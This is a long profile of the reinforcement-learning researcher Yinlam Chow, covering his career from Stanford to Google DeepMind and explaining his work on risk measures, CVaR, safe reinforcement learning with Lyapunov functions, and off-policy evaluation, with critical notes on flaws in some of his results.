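# Yinlam Chow: from risk-sensitive control at Stanford to language models at Google DeepMind

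## Who is Yinlam Chow, and where has he worked?

Yinlam Chow is a researcher at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. He works on reinforcement learning, in which a computer program learns to make decisions by trying them and receiving rewards or penalties. He trained in mechanical and then aerospace engineering, received a doctorate from Stanford University in 2017, and has since worked mostly at DeepMind and Google. His early papers are about decisions in which a rare outcome can be very bad, and about programs that must stay within safety limits while they are still learning. Since 2023, most of his papers have been about language models, the systems behind chatbots, and how to train them with reinforcement learning.

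### Four ideas from a drive to work

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard mathematical model of a task in which someone makes a series of decisions and chance partly determines what follows each one. Driving to work is an example. At each junction, the driver picks a road and spends some minutes reaching the next junction. The MDP has states (the junctions, together with their traffic and weather), actions (the roads out), a cost for each action in each state (the minutes), and probabilities for the next state. Those probabilities depend only on the present state and the chosen action, not on how the driver reached the junction.

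A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each situation, such as turning left at the church unless there is a queue. With a good map and reliable traffic statistics, the driver could work out the best policy before setting out. A newcomer to the town has neither, so she tries different roads, notes how long they take and gradually favours the choices that went well. This is reinforcement learning (RL), which means learning a policy by trial, from rewards or costs.

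What counts as the best policy depends on how one scores a whole journey. Chow (2017), in *Risk-Sensitive and Data-Driven Sequential Decision Making*, his thesis, writes the usual aim as choosing the policy that minimises

E[ Σ γᵗ C(xₜ, aₜ) ],

where xₜ and aₜ are the state and the action at step t, C is the cost, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make later costs count for less. The E stands for the expectation, the average over everything that chance might do. Someone who judges a policy by its average cost alone is risk-neutral.

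Suppose the ring road takes 30 minutes every morning. The river road takes 20 minutes on 99 mornings out of 100, but on the other morning it is flooded, the car stalls, and the driver loses 500 minutes. The average for the river road is 0.99 × 20 + 0.01 × 500 = 24.8 minutes, so a risk-neutral driver takes it. That may well be the right choice if a flood only means she misses a day at the office. If the 500 stands in for a wrecked car or worse, she might want to know about that risk, but the average doesn't show it, because a road that took exactly 24.8 minutes every day would have the same average.

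The average can also mislead if the probabilities are wrong. If floods actually come one morning in 30, the river road averages 36 minutes and the ring road is faster on average. The two roads average the same time at about one flood in 48 mornings, and a newcomer could easily misjudge that frequency. Chow criticizes the risk-neutral criterion for ignoring both the spread of outcomes and errors in the model.

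People use it anyway because it makes a good policy easier to find. The mathematician Richard Bellman showed, in a classic result, that a risk-neutral decision maker can do as well as possible with a fixed rule that depends only on the present state. The driver does not need to remember that she has already lost ten minutes this morning. With other ways of scoring a journey, she may have to remember it, and the search for a good policy gets much harder.

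### Education and posts

Most of the dates below come from Chow's Google Research staff page, *Yinlam Chow*, and from the Croucher Foundation, a Hong Kong charity that funds scientific study and supported his doctorate.

| Date | Degree or post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | BEng in mechanical engineering, first-class honours | University of Hong Kong |
| 2011 | MS in aeronautics and astronautics | Purdue University |
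| 2014 | Croucher Foundation scholarship | Stanford University |
| 2016–2017 | Research scientist | Osaro |
| 2017 | PhD (thesis dated March) | Stanford University, Institute for Computational and Mathematical Engineering |
| 2017–2019 | Research scientist | DeepMind |
| From 2019 | Research scientist | Google Research |
| By December 2024 | Researcher, going by his papers | Google DeepMind |

In his thesis, Chow thanks his friends for five years at Stanford, which puts his arrival there around 2012. He worked in the Autonomous Systems Laboratory, which develops control methods for robots, vehicles and spacecraft, a field close to his background in aerospace engineering. He credits the work of Benjamin Van Roy, the Stanford professor who chaired his thesis committee, with helping to start his interest in reinforcement learning. In 2016, before finishing the thesis, he took his first job at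 Osaro, a San Francisco company that makes learning software for industrial robots.

The staff page dates the end of Chow's time at DeepMind to 2019 but gives no starting date for Google Research. A workshop that Chow helped to organise that December suggests the move had happened by then. NeurIPS's entry for the workshop, *Safety and Robustness in Decision-making*, names five organisers, and the workshop's own site, NeurIPS (2019), lists their institutions without matching them to people. Four of the institutions fit the other four organisers, which leaves Google Research for Chow.

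### Google Research or Google DeepMind?

On 20 April 2023 Google merged DeepMind, the laboratory that Demis Hassabis and others started in 2010, with the Brain team from Google Research, as Hassabis (2023) told employees in *Announcing Google DeepMind*. The rest of Google Research remained a separate organisation, according to Pichai and Hassabis in *Google DeepMind*.

Sources disagree about which side of that line Chow is on. His staff page still lists him at Google Research, but the biography there looks old. An earlier copy of the page had the same wording when its newest papers were from 2024. The page now lists papers up to 2026. The biography credits him with "over 30 papers" and work on robotics, power systems and recommendation, but does not mention language models.

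His old group, the Stanford Autonomous Systems Laboratory, lists him among its alumni as working at Google DeepMind, but the list is weak evidence that he works there.

 

The same list still has other alumni at Google Brain, which merged with DeepMind in 2023. The label "Google DeepMind" is also ambiguous, because Chow already gave it as his employer in *Safety in Sequential Decision Making*, a talk from about January 2019, four years before the merger.

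Research papers are better evidence because they give each author's affiliation at the time. *Demystifying Embedding Spaces using Large Language Models* (Tennenholtz, Chow and colleagues, October 2023), published six months after the merger, lists all its authors at Google Research. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, December 2024) lists Chow at Google DeepMind and two of his regular co-authors at Google Research, so the distinction was deliberate. *MaxIM* (Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues, November 2026) again lists Chow at Google DeepMind, which is about as good as public evidence of his present post can be.

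The date of the move is less certain, but it falls between those papers of October 2023 and December 2024, assuming that he kept his address up to date. In April 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced in *Building for our AI future* that teams building AI models in Google Research would move to Google DeepMind. Pichai mentioned no individual researchers at Chow's level, and Chow may have moved for another reason. Chow has certainly helped build models since then. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists him as a contributor to Gemma 3, a family of language models that Google lets anyone download.

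Chow was probably never in Google Brain, though the evidence is thin. *CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) lists both Chow and his co-author Ofir Nachum under Google Research. That does not rule out Brain, because Brain was part of Google Research and Chow's 2019 slides place Nachum in Brain. The October 2023 paper is stronger evidence, because it still lists Chow under Google Research after the Brain team had moved to Google DeepMind.

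### The people he has worked with

Marco Pavone supervised Chow's doctorate at Stanford, where he is now an associate professor of aeronautics and astronautics and directs the Autonomous Systems Laboratory.

Shie Mannor and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh, both from outside Stanford, had a large part in Chow's thesis, and he thanks them as mentors and friends. Mannor was at the Technion in Israel, and the *Safe Reinforcement Learning Online Seminar* lists him there and at Nvidia Research. Ghavamzadeh was at Adobe Research and had moved to Facebook's AI research group by the time of the 2019 talk. Chow writes that Ghavamzadeh put a good deal of effort into advising him on his career. He and Chow have continued to publish together, from a 2016 paper on improving a policy without making it worse to a 2025 paper on artificial conversations for training recommender systems.

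Nachum began working with Chow during Chow's DeepMind years, when they worked on safe learning from different parts of Google. Both also helped write *CoinDICE* and a 2023 paper on managing dialogue. *CoinDICE* presents a method for estimating how well an untried policy would do and how uncertain that estimate is.

Craig Boutilier and Guy Tennenholtz worked with Chow during his language-model years. Both were at Google Research when they wrote the October 2023 paper with him. Boutilier is still there. Tennenholtz has since moved to Noetive, but Jeong and colleagues note that he did his work on *MaxIM* while at Google.

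### Public statements

Chow has said little in public outside his papers. The fullest record is the slides for the 2019 talk, which are kept with the materials from a winter school and conference on power grids in Santa Fe. The organiser's calendar, CNLS (2019), lists the event for 7–11 January 2019.

Chow begins the talk by listing obstacles to using reinforcement learning in the real world, including noisy data, too little data, unknown reward functions and the lack of safety guarantees. He then discusses two safety problems. The first is how to train a policy from existing data so that it does no worse than the policy already in use. The second is how to respect limits the environment imposes. His examples involve collisions, speed and fuel limits, traffic rules, overheating equipment and the satisfaction of people who use an online recommender.

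He also distinguishes two meanings of "safe". The stricter one requires a high probability that the system never enters a dangerous region, while the looser one lets it enter but not stay long. The driver would have to keep off the flooded road entirely under the first, but could spend a minute or two on it under the second. A robot that could hit someone needs the stricter rule, and Chow suggests the looser one for the upkeep of a data centre.

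In the slides, Chow acknowledges that his method is provably optimal only under restricted conditions, and that the theory covers MDPs but not the function approximation (in practice, usually neural networks) that large problems require. He also puts an asterisk on the word "Guarantee" where he claims to guarantee safety during training.

In their call for papers for the December 2019 workshop, the organisers, Ghavamzadeh, Mannor, Yisong Yue, Marek Petrik and Chow, wrote that the spread of automated decision-making "creates an immense responsibility for designers of these systems". They wanted systems that stay safe for their users and perform well even when the data are noisy, the environment changes or the model is wrong, and they named self-driving cars, power systems, health care and finance among the uses where this matters. Because five people wrote the call, it is a limited guide to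 Chow's own views.

A search found no interviews, posts or signed statements by Chow on AI risk or governance, so any account of his views on those subjects has to rely on his papers.

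## What did his Stanford thesis show about decisions under risk?

Chow argues that the risk-neutral criterion, average cost, ignores both rare, severe outcomes and errors in the model, so he replaces it with measures that concentrate on the bad outcomes. Most of his thesis is about how to find a good policy under those measures.

### Two measures of risk

The value-at-risk (VaR) at level α is the cost exceeded in at most a share α of cases. The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst share α of cases. For a random cost Z, Chow gives the formula

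CVaR_α(Z) = min over w of { w + E[(Z − w)⁺] / α },

where (Z − w)⁺ is the amount by which the cost exceeds w, or zero if it does not. The VaR is a value of w that achieves the minimum.

Suppose route A always costs 5, while route B costs 2 with probability 0.95 and 42 with probability 0.05. Route B costs 4 on average. Its VaR at α = 0.1 is 2, because the cost exceeds 2 in only 5% of cases, and it would still be 2 if the higher cost were 42,000. The average and the VaR are both below 5, so a driver who minimizes either one takes route B. But the worst 10% of cases on route B are the 5% in which the cost is 42 and another 5% in which it is 2. The CVaR is the average over these cases, 22, so a driver who minimizes CVaR takes route A. With w = 2, the formula gives the same value, 2 + (0.05 × 40)/0.1 = 22.

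VaR also gives odd results when costs are added together. Three independent trips on route B have a VaR of 2 each, but their total has a VaR of 46, because there is a 14% chance that at least one of them goes wrong. CVaR avoids this because it is a coherent risk measure, meaning it meets four conditions. A cost that is never higher than another cannot be riskier. Adding a fixed sum to a cost adds the same sum to its risk, and doubling the cost doubles the risk. The last condition, which VaR fails, is that the risk of a blend of two costs is never higher than the same blend of their separate risks.

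### A recursion for CVaR

Chapter 2 of the thesis also expresses CVaR as the highest average cost an imagined opponent could produce by changing the probabilities, without multiplying any of them by more than 1/α. On route B with α = 0.1, the opponent can multiply by at most 10, so he raises the probability of paying 42 from 0.05 to 0.5. The average becomes 0.5 × 42 + 0.5 × 2 = 22, as before.

This connects the two complaints, since a policy with a low CVaR also has a low average cost when the model's probabilities are wrong by a limited amount. Chow extends the idea to a series of decisions. The opponent can now change the probabilities at every step, but the product of his multipliers along any one path cannot exceed 1/α. With a budget of 10, the opponent could double one probability and multiply a later one by five, but not multiply by ten at every step. Chow considers this much less conservative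 than the common form of robust planning, in which the worst can happen at every step.

Computing a policy requires breaking the CVaR of the whole journey into steps. Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler had already shown how to do this for a given policy, by letting the risk level change along the way. If the driver on route B meets the flood, she is in the worst 10% of cases, so all her remaining possible outcomes count and the level rises from 0.1 to 1. If there is no flood, only about 5% of what can still happen belongs to the original worst 10%, so the level falls to about 0.05.

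Chow adds the current level, y, to the state and writes an equation like Bellman's:

V(x, y) = min over a of [ C(x, a) + γ · max over ξ of Σ ξ(x′) P(x′ | x, a) V(x′, y·ξ(x′)) ].

V(x, y) should be the lowest CVaR that any policy can achieve from state x at level y. The driver chooses an action a, and the opponent then chooses a multiplier ξ(x′) for the probability of each possible next state x′. No multiplier can exceed 1/y, and the new probabilities must add up to 1. At the next state, the level is y·ξ(x′).

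Value iteration is the standard way to solve such an equation. It starts with a guess for V, uses the right-hand side to compute a new V, and repeats. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Because y can take any value between 0 and 1, Chow computes V at a limited number of levels of y and draws straight lines between the values of y·V. That product is concave in y (its graph never bends upwards), which lets him bound the error from the straight lines. He claims that this error vanishes as the levels get closer together, and that a single computation gives the best policy for every starting α. He had published the method with Aviv Tamar, Mannor and Pavone in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015).

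Chow tested it on a simulated vehicle crossing a 64 × 53 grid with 80 obstacles. Each move cost 1, hitting an obstacle cost 40 and ended the trip, and on 5% of moves the vehicle went in a random direction. Using an accurate map, he computed a risk-neutral policy, which minimizes average cost, and another policy that minimizes CVaR at α = 0.11. He then shifted each obstacle by one cell with probability 0.5 and ran each policy 400 times on the altered maps. The risk-neutral policy failed more than 120 times and the CVaR policy 5 times. On successful runs, the CVaR policy's average cost was only 4% higher (18.9 against 18.1). The test covered only one map and one kind of map error.

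### The mistake in the recursion

Hau, Delage and colleagues, including Ghavamzadeh, showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) that the recursion does not always find the best policy. They thank Chow for comments that inspired the paper.

The mistake is in the order of the choices. To find the CVaR of a policy, one first fixes the policy and then lets the opponent choose the worst probabilities. In Chow's equation, the action at a later state can depend on y, which depends on the multipliers the opponent has just chosen, so the driver can adapt to the opponent's choice. She cannot do this in reality, because the opponent is only a device for calculating an average over bad cases. Mathematically, Chow swapped a minimum and a maximum, which can change the answer.

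The counterexample of Hau and colleagues uses rewards, so higher numbers are better, and sets α = 0.5. A player starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first, she can take 0 for certain or gamble, losing 50 with probability 0.4 and winning 100 with probability 0.6. In the second, she receives 10.

If she takes the 0, the worst half of cases averages 0. If she gambles, the worst half is the 20% of cases in which she loses 50 and the 30% in which she receives 10, which average −14. The best possible CVaR is therefore 0, but the recursion gives 4. If the opponent put all the weight on the first state, she would switch to the gamble, which is worth 40 on average. So in the recursion the opponent puts only 60% of the weight there, where both choices are worth 4. Using more levels of y does not help, because the equation itself is wrong.

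Hau and colleagues suggest that people missed the mistake because the recursion works for evaluating a fixed policy, as long as the policy's actions do not depend on y. A similar recursion for VaR works even for finding the best policy, because with rewards it involves two maximisations and their order does not matter. The grid results still show how often two particular policies crashed, but not that the CVaR policy was the best available.

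Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, explained the failure in more detail and proved that any error in the recursion's value for the policy it returns makes that policy look better than it is. In a version of the example with three actions in the first state, the recursion returns a policy that takes the second action if y is at most 0.5 and the first action otherwise. Starting from α = 0.5, y stays at 0.5, so the player takes the second action. The worst half of cases is then exactly those that pass through the first state. For the opponent to put all his weight on them, y would have to rise to 1, but the policy takes the first action there. The recursion therefore leaves out the true worst case. The third action would have been the best choice.

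The same example undermines the claim that one computation can serve every starting α. For starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the best actions are the second, third and first, respectively. Yet under each of these best policies y is 0.5 when the player has to choose, so a rule based only on the state and y cannot be right for all three. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each risk level that matters. They leave open whether a corrected recursion could do this exactly. Such a recursion would be attractive because y stays between 0 and 1, whereas the established alternative tracks the total cost so far, which has no natural bound and is harder to divide into a manageable number of values.

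### Putting a price on risk

Chapter 3 takes that alternative, so the mistake does not affect it. It uses the first formula for CVaR, which has a minimum over w. Choosing the policy and choosing w are both minimisations, so one can do them in either order.

The aim in this chapter is to minimise the average cost while keeping the CVaR of a second cost below a limit β. The two costs can also be the same, in which case the limit applies to the bad cases of the cost that one is minimising. Chow uses the Lagrangian method, which replaces the limit with a price λ for breaking it. The quantity to minimise becomes

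average cost + λ × (CVaR − β).

If the policy exceeds the risk limit, the program raises λ, which penalizes risk more heavily. If the policy is below the limit, the program lowers λ. It learns from simulated runs, adjusting w fastest, the policy more slowly and λ slowest, so that each adjustment can treat the slower ones as nearly fixed. Chow proves that under certain conditions this process settles on a locally optimal policy, meaning one that no small change would improve, though a very different policy might still be better.

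His policy-gradient algorithm changes the policy after a batch of complete runs. His actor-critic algorithm also learns to estimate future costs, so it can change the policy after every step. An early form of this work, with Ghavamzadeh, appeared as *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs* (2014). The full version, *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, by Chow, Ghavamzadeh, Lucas Janson and Pavone, appeared in volume 18 of the Journal of Machine Learning Research. Citations date the paper to 2017 or 2018.

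In the first test, a buyer has up to 20 periods to accept a price. The price starts at 1, and in each period it doubles with probability 0.65 or halves with probability 0.35. Waiting costs 0.1 per period. The limit on the CVaR is 3, with α = 0.05. Chow ran each finished policy 10,000 times.

| Method | Average cost | Standard deviation | CVaR (worst 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, risk-neutral | 1.177 | 1.065 | 4.464 |
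| Policy gradient, CVaR limit | 1.997 | 0.060 | 2.000 |
| Policy gradient, VaR limit | 1.994 | 0.121 | 2.058 |
| Actor-critic, risk-neutral | 1.113 | 0.607 | 3.331 |
| Actor-critic, CVaR limit, w updated every step | 1.326 | 0.322 | 2.145 |
| Actor-critic, CVaR limit, w updated after each run | 1.343 | 0.346 | 2.208 |
| Actor-critic, VaR limit | 1.817 | 0.753 | 4.006 |

Both risk-neutral policies exceed the CVaR limit of 3, while all the policies with a CVaR limit stay within it. The policy-gradient one is far too cautious, though, raising the average cost by 70% to reach a CVaR of 2 when 3 would have been enough. Chow attributes this to local optimality and suggests mixing the cautious policy with the risk-neutral one until the mixture just meets the limit. The actor-critic policies raise the average cost by only about 20%.

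The last row shows why the choice of measure matters. The VaR limit lowered VaR from 3.220 to 2.300, but the worst 5% of cases had a higher average cost than with no limit.

The second test is less convincing. It used an Adobe simulator trained on data from a large company's website. A program chooses among four classes of advertisement over 15 steps and earns 1 for each click. With a CVaR limit, the average number of clicks (counting later ones slightly less) fell from 0.396 to 0.287 for policy gradient and from 0.581 to 0.253 for actor-critic. The standard deviations fell from 1.898 to 0.914 and from 2.778 to 0.634, respectively. Chow also reports that the average over the worst 5% of users rose from 0.037 to 0.126 for policy gradient and from 0 to 0.137 for actor-critic.

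Those last figures cannot be right. A click in the final step still counts for about 0.74, so an average of 0.287 means that fewer than 40% of users clicked at all, and the worst 5% must average exactly zero. The test shows that the limit made results less variable and reduced clicks, but it does not support Chow's claim that the method guaranteed a minimum revenue in the worst cases.

### Judging risk again at each step

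Applying a risk measure once to the total cost can lead to plans that the decision maker later wants to abandon. In an example that Chow adapts, a trader loses 100 if two flips of a biased coin differ and nothing if they match. She knows only that the probability of heads is either 0.4 or 0.6, and she judges the bet by the worse of the two expected losses. Before the first flip, the worse expected loss is 48, so she would rather take the bet than pay 50 for certain. After the first flip, whichever way it lands, the worse expected loss is 60, and she would rather pay the 50. Her judgement lacks time consistency, the property that a plan judged best now is still judged best later. The CVaR of a total cost can have the same problem.

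Chapters 4 and 5 restore time consistency by measuring risk one step at a time, as Z₀ + ρ(Z₁ + ρ(Z₂ + …)), where each Z is the cost of a step and ρ is a coherent risk measure. In chapter 4, Chow applies this to model predictive control, in which a controller plans a few steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. One test simulates a car with adaptive cruise control behind a car that brakes abruptly and unpredictably. The risk-sensitive controller had a 6% higher average cost than a risk-neutral one (451 against 424) and a 25% lower standard deviation (9.6 against 12.7). Chapter 5 sets a limit on risk, measured in the same way, and adds the remaining risk allowance to the state. This soon becomes slow to compute. On a toy problem with three states and two actions, dividing the allowance into 5 regions took 21 seconds per planning step, and dividing it into 150 took about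 four hours.

Chow notes in chapter 2 that measuring risk step by step, which gives time consistency, is also very conservative because it allows for the worst at every step. A designer therefore has to choose between a measure that is easy to interpret over the whole process and one that never leads the decision-maker to change their mind.

### Chow's views on safety in the thesis

Reward shaping, a common way to make a learning system safer, adds intermediate rewards to guide the system or, in this case, penalties for entering dangerous states. Chow gives two reasons to prefer an explicit measure of risk such as CVaR. First, a designer who does not know where the model is wrong will find it hard to place the penalties. CVaR does not require the designer to locate these errors, because the imagined opponent looks for the ones that would do the most harm. Second, Chow cites work in which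 training with CVaR on a range of simulated environments produced policies that also coped with environments outside that range.

His second reason is that attitudes to risk should change with the situation. A football team that is a goal behind with ten minutes left should attack, and a team that is a goal ahead should defend. Chow writes that he does not know how to get this behaviour from reward shaping. The example is weak, however, because maximising the chance of winning, an ordinary risk-neutral aim, would produce the same behaviour if the team's policy took account of the score and the clock.

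For investment and online marketing, Chow would put the risk measure into the objective. For engineering problems such as planning a robot's movements, he prefers a separate limit on risk, because a limit can enforce safety.

In the concluding chapter, Chow treats bad luck and a wrong model as problems that the same methods can address, and suggests that many of his algorithms would also work for a wider class of planning problems with uncertain models. He calls reducing the worst costs "extremely important" for a risk-averse decision maker, especially when those costs are catastrophic. His topics for future work include how a risk-sensitive system should explore, and how his methods relate to safe policy improvement, the problem of changing a policy without making it worse.

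## How did he approach safe learning at DeepMind and Google?

A robot that learns by trial and error can crash while it is learning. The Lagrangian method in Chow's thesis does little to prevent this, because it raises the penalty for breaking a limit only after the policy has broken it. The final policy may be safe, but the robot also has to run earlier policies to collect data, and some of those are probably unsafe. At DeepMind, Chow looked for a way to keep every policy within the limit, including those used during training.

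Chow, Nachum, Edgar Duenez-Guzman and Ghavamzadeh proposed using Lyapunov functions for safe reinforcement learning in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Duenez-Guzman and Ghavamzadeh were also at DeepMind at the time.

### A budget for the whole run

They treat the problem as a constrained MDP, in which a second, separately counted cost must stay within a budget. Besides the ordinary cost of each action, every state x has a constraint cost d(x), which might be 1 at an obstacle and 0 elsewhere. The aim is to minimise the average ordinary cost while keeping

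E[ Σ d(xₜ) ] ≤ d₀,

where d₀ is the budget for the whole run.

This budget limits only the average constraint cost. In runs of 20 steps, a policy that touches nothing in 95% of runs and sits on an obstacle for all 20 steps in the other 5% meets a budget of 1.0. The constraint is therefore risk-neutral, unlike the CVaR limit in the thesis. A designer who wants a stricter rule can have the state record whether the agent has already entered a dangerous region, and assign a constraint cost of 1 to the first entry only. The average constraint cost is then the probability of ever entering such a region, which the designer can cap at, say, 1%.

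A simple way to stay within the budget is to divide it equally among the steps. With a budget of 1.0 and 20 steps, the agent would avoid any action with an expected constraint cost above 0.05 at the next step. This is safe but much too strict, because the agent could never deliberately cross a single obstacle, even though the total budget would allow it.

### Turning the budget into a check at each step

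Engineers prove that a system settles down by finding a Lyapunov function, a quantity, such as energy, that keeps falling. Here, a Lyapunov function L bounds the future constraint cost from each state x. One can think of L(x) as the part of the budget held in reserve there.

The reserve must be zero at the end of the run and no more than d₀ at the start. At every state in between, it must cover the present constraint cost plus the average reserve needed at the next state:

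L(x) ≥ d(x) + Σ π(a|x) P(x′|x, a) L(x′),

where π(a|x) is the probability that the policy takes action a, and the sum runs over actions and next states. Any policy that passes this check at every state is safe. The reserve at the start covers the first constraint cost and the reserve at the second state, which covers the second cost and the reserve at the third, and so on to the end.

To build L, Chow and his co-authors begin with a baseline policy that they already know to be safe. Its own expected constraint cost from each state onwards would satisfy the conditions, but would leave a new policy no room to spend more than the baseline. They therefore add an allowance for each step, which in its simplest form is

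ε = (d₀ − the baseline's average constraint cost) / the expected number of steps.

Suppose the budget is 1.0, the baseline spends 0.6 on average, and every run lasts 20 steps. The unspent 0.4, spread over 20 steps, gives an allowance of 0.02 per step. The reserve at any state is what the baseline would spend from there on, plus 0.02 for each remaining step. At the start, the reserve is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0, the whole budget.

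Suppose the agent is on clear ground with ten steps left, and the baseline would use another 0.30 from here. The reserve is 0.50. The baseline's next action leads to a state that requires a reserve of 0.30 + 9 × 0.02 = 0.48. A shortcut leads closer to the obstacles, where the baseline would use 0.35, so it requires 0.53. The policy can't always take the shortcut, but it can do so with probability 0.4, because 0.4 × 0.53 + 0.6 × 0.48 = 0.50.

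The improved policy then becomes the new baseline, and the program recalculates the allowance. If the new policy uses 0.9 on average, only 0.005 per step is left for the next improvement.

### What the guarantee requires

Chow and colleagues call this procedure safe policy iteration. They prove that, with a known model and exact calculations, it never turns a safe policy into an unsafe one and never raises the ordinary cost. With a small technical change, the policies also converge.

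They may not converge to the best policy, though. The proof of optimality assumes that the baseline is already very close to an optimal policy. In the example above, if no step has a constraint cost above 1, the two policies' action probabilities may differ by at most 0.4/(2 × 20²) = 0.0005 in any state. If the optimal policy always takes the shortcut, the baseline must already take it at least 99.95% of the time. Nobody can check this condition directly without knowing the optimal policy. According to the paper, its practical algorithms have no guarantee of optimality, though they often came close in tests.

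The need for a safe baseline policy may matter more in practice. Chow and his co-authors suggest using the policy with the lowest possible constraint cost. But in an unfamiliar environment, finding that policy may itself take trial and error, so someone would have to supply a cautious policy from elsewhere.

### Tests on a grid

In the first tests, an agent crosses a 25 × 25 grid to a destination worth 1,000 points. It loses 1 point per move, and 5% of moves go in a random direction. The agent may pass through obstacles, but no more than five times on average.

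When the algorithms had a full map, safe policy iteration stayed within the budget and found good routes at every obstacle density tested, up to 50%. Dividing the budget equally was also safe, but it hardly improved on the cautious baseline. The Lagrangian method was nearly optimal in most settings but went over budget as the obstacles became denser. Linear programming, which solves the problem exactly, took more than 9,500 seconds on a 60 × 60 grid, while safe policy iteration took about 1,500 seconds (60 rounds of about 25 seconds each).

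Chow and his co-authors then tested agents that had no map and had to learn with neural networks, either from their position or from a picture of the grid. The Lagrangian method often got less reward than the Lyapunov method and was more likely to break the limit during training, even after an extensive search for a good penalty weight. With the Lyapunov method, once the agent had found a safe policy, all its later policies were safe. But these runs started from a randomised policy to make the task harder, so they show that the method can keep an agent safe, not that the agent was safe from the beginning.

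### Neural-network policies and a real robot

An agent on a grid has four possible moves, but a robot can choose any speed or steering angle within a range. It also has infinitely many possible states, so a program can't run the check at each one. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) offered two ways around these problems.

One is to adjust the parameters of the policy network until the check holds on average over a sample of states. This is practical, but a large excess in one state can be offset by caution in others. The other is to add a final layer to the network that corrects each action as it comes out. The layer approximates the check with a straight line and changes the action as little as possible to satisfy it. If the network proposes action a and the baseline would take a_B, the corrected action is

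a − g · max(0, g·(a − a_B) − ε) / (g·g),

where g is the rate at which the expected constraint cost rises with the action. (The paper prints a plus sign in place of the first minus, which would make the violation worse.) Suppose each extra metre per second adds 0.1 to the expected constraint cost, the baseline speed is 1.0 and the allowance is 0.02. If the network proposes a speed of 1.5, the extra cost is 0.05, so the layer reduces the speed to 1.2.

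In simulated movement tasks, such as controlling a two-legged runner with a speed limit, both versions soon brought the constraint cost below its limit, while the Lagrangian method's cost fluctuated around it. Correcting the actions often led to faster learning and fewer violations than adjusting the parameters.

The results on simulated robot navigation were more mixed. A robot had to reach a goal it could not see while keeping the total force of its collisions under a limit, so it could brush against a wall but not ram it. The Lyapunov policies succeeded more often than the Lagrangian and unconstrained ones, including in a building much larger than the one used for training. But at the end of training, every method still exceeded the collision limit on average. Chow and his colleagues blame approximation errors and randomness, and suggest that the limit may have been too strict.

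They also ran one of the policies on a real Fetch robot, which covered 500 metres in an ordinary office, repeating 12 routes five times each. It avoided people and stayed still several times when it could not find a clear path. It also wobbled, which it had not done in simulation, probably because its wheels slipped. The results are encouraging, but the trial did not compare the policy with any other. It also did not test whether a real machine can learn safely, because the robot had learned in simulation.

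The paper claims safety throughout training only when "ignoring errors resulting from function approximation", and these errors can be large compared with the allowance. In the earlier example, if the network underestimated the extra constraint cost of the chosen actions by 0.03 at every step, the total could reach 1.6 instead of 1.0. As a safeguard, the authors add an update that lowers the constraint cost when the policy exceeds the limit. Like the Lagrange multiplier, this update corrects violations after they happen, so with neural networks the advantage over the Lagrangian method is a matter of degree, and the evidence for it comes more from experiments than from the proof.

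Chow also worked on continuous actions with Boutilier at Google Research. *CAQL* (Ryu, Chow and colleagues, 2019) showed how to find the action that a neural network scores highest by solving an optimisation problem exactly. The method worked especially well when the actions were tightly limited. One motivation was recommender systems, where an action can be a long list of numbers describing an item to suggest. Chow's interest in these systems led towards his later work with users.

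### Judging a policy before using it

In medicine, education and online recommendation, even trying out a policy can be expensive or risky. Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy would do from data gathered by other policies. The classic method weights each recorded run by multiplying together one ratio per step, the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action divided by the old policy's. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability, and the new one takes the first action 75% of the time. Each step then multiplies the weight by 1.5 or 0.5. After 20 steps, the weights range from less than a millionth to more than 3,300, with a variance of about 86. After 100 steps, the variance is about 5 billion, so the estimate can depend almost entirely on a few runs.

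In *DualDICE*, Nachum, Chow and colleagues (2019) instead weight each combination of state and action. The weight is the share of time the new policy would spend there (counting later steps less), divided by that combination's share of the data. If the shares are 20% and 10%, rewards there count double. The first share, n, is unknown because nobody has seen the new policy in use. If m is the second share, ½mx² − nx is smallest when x is n/m, the weight they want. To avoid needing n, they write x as the value of an auxiliary function at one step minus its expected, discounted value at the next. When they add up the nx terms over a whole run, everything cancels except the function's value at the start. The program can therefore learn the weights from recorded steps, starting states and the new policy's choices, without knowing which policies produced the data.

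DualDICE did about as well as an earlier method that also estimates visiting frequencies on a small taxi simulation that allowed exact calculation. It came close to the true values on two control tasks that required neural networks, balancing a pole and moving a robot arm. The earlier method was much less accurate on the pole and too unstable to learn anything on the arm. Nachum and colleagues left tests on real data for later. Their method assumes that the data include everything the new policy might do, so it can't judge a dangerous action that nobody has tried.

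### Learning from more than the worst runs

Chow returned to CVaR with Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and Ido Greenberg of the Technion. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Chow et al., 2022) examines the usual way of training a policy for a good CVaR, which is to collect a batch of runs and learn only from the worst share α. With α = 0.05 and 400 runs, the program learns from 20 and discards 380. This wastes data, and the program may never learn from a good strategy, because runs that use it aren't among the worst. Greenberg, Chow and colleagues call this second problem "blindness to success".

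Their example is a maze with a short path and a long one. The agent earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses 1 point per step, with a limit of 32 steps. On 20% of runs, a guard on the short path takes away an average of 32 points. The short path has the better average score, but the long path has the better CVaR. During standard CVaR training, the agent took the long path in up to half the runs in a batch, but none of those runs was ever among the worst 5%. Most of the time, in all of the worst runs, the agent wandered until its steps ran out, without meeting the guard or reaching the target. These runs all scored −32, so the agent had no differences to learn from and stopped improving.

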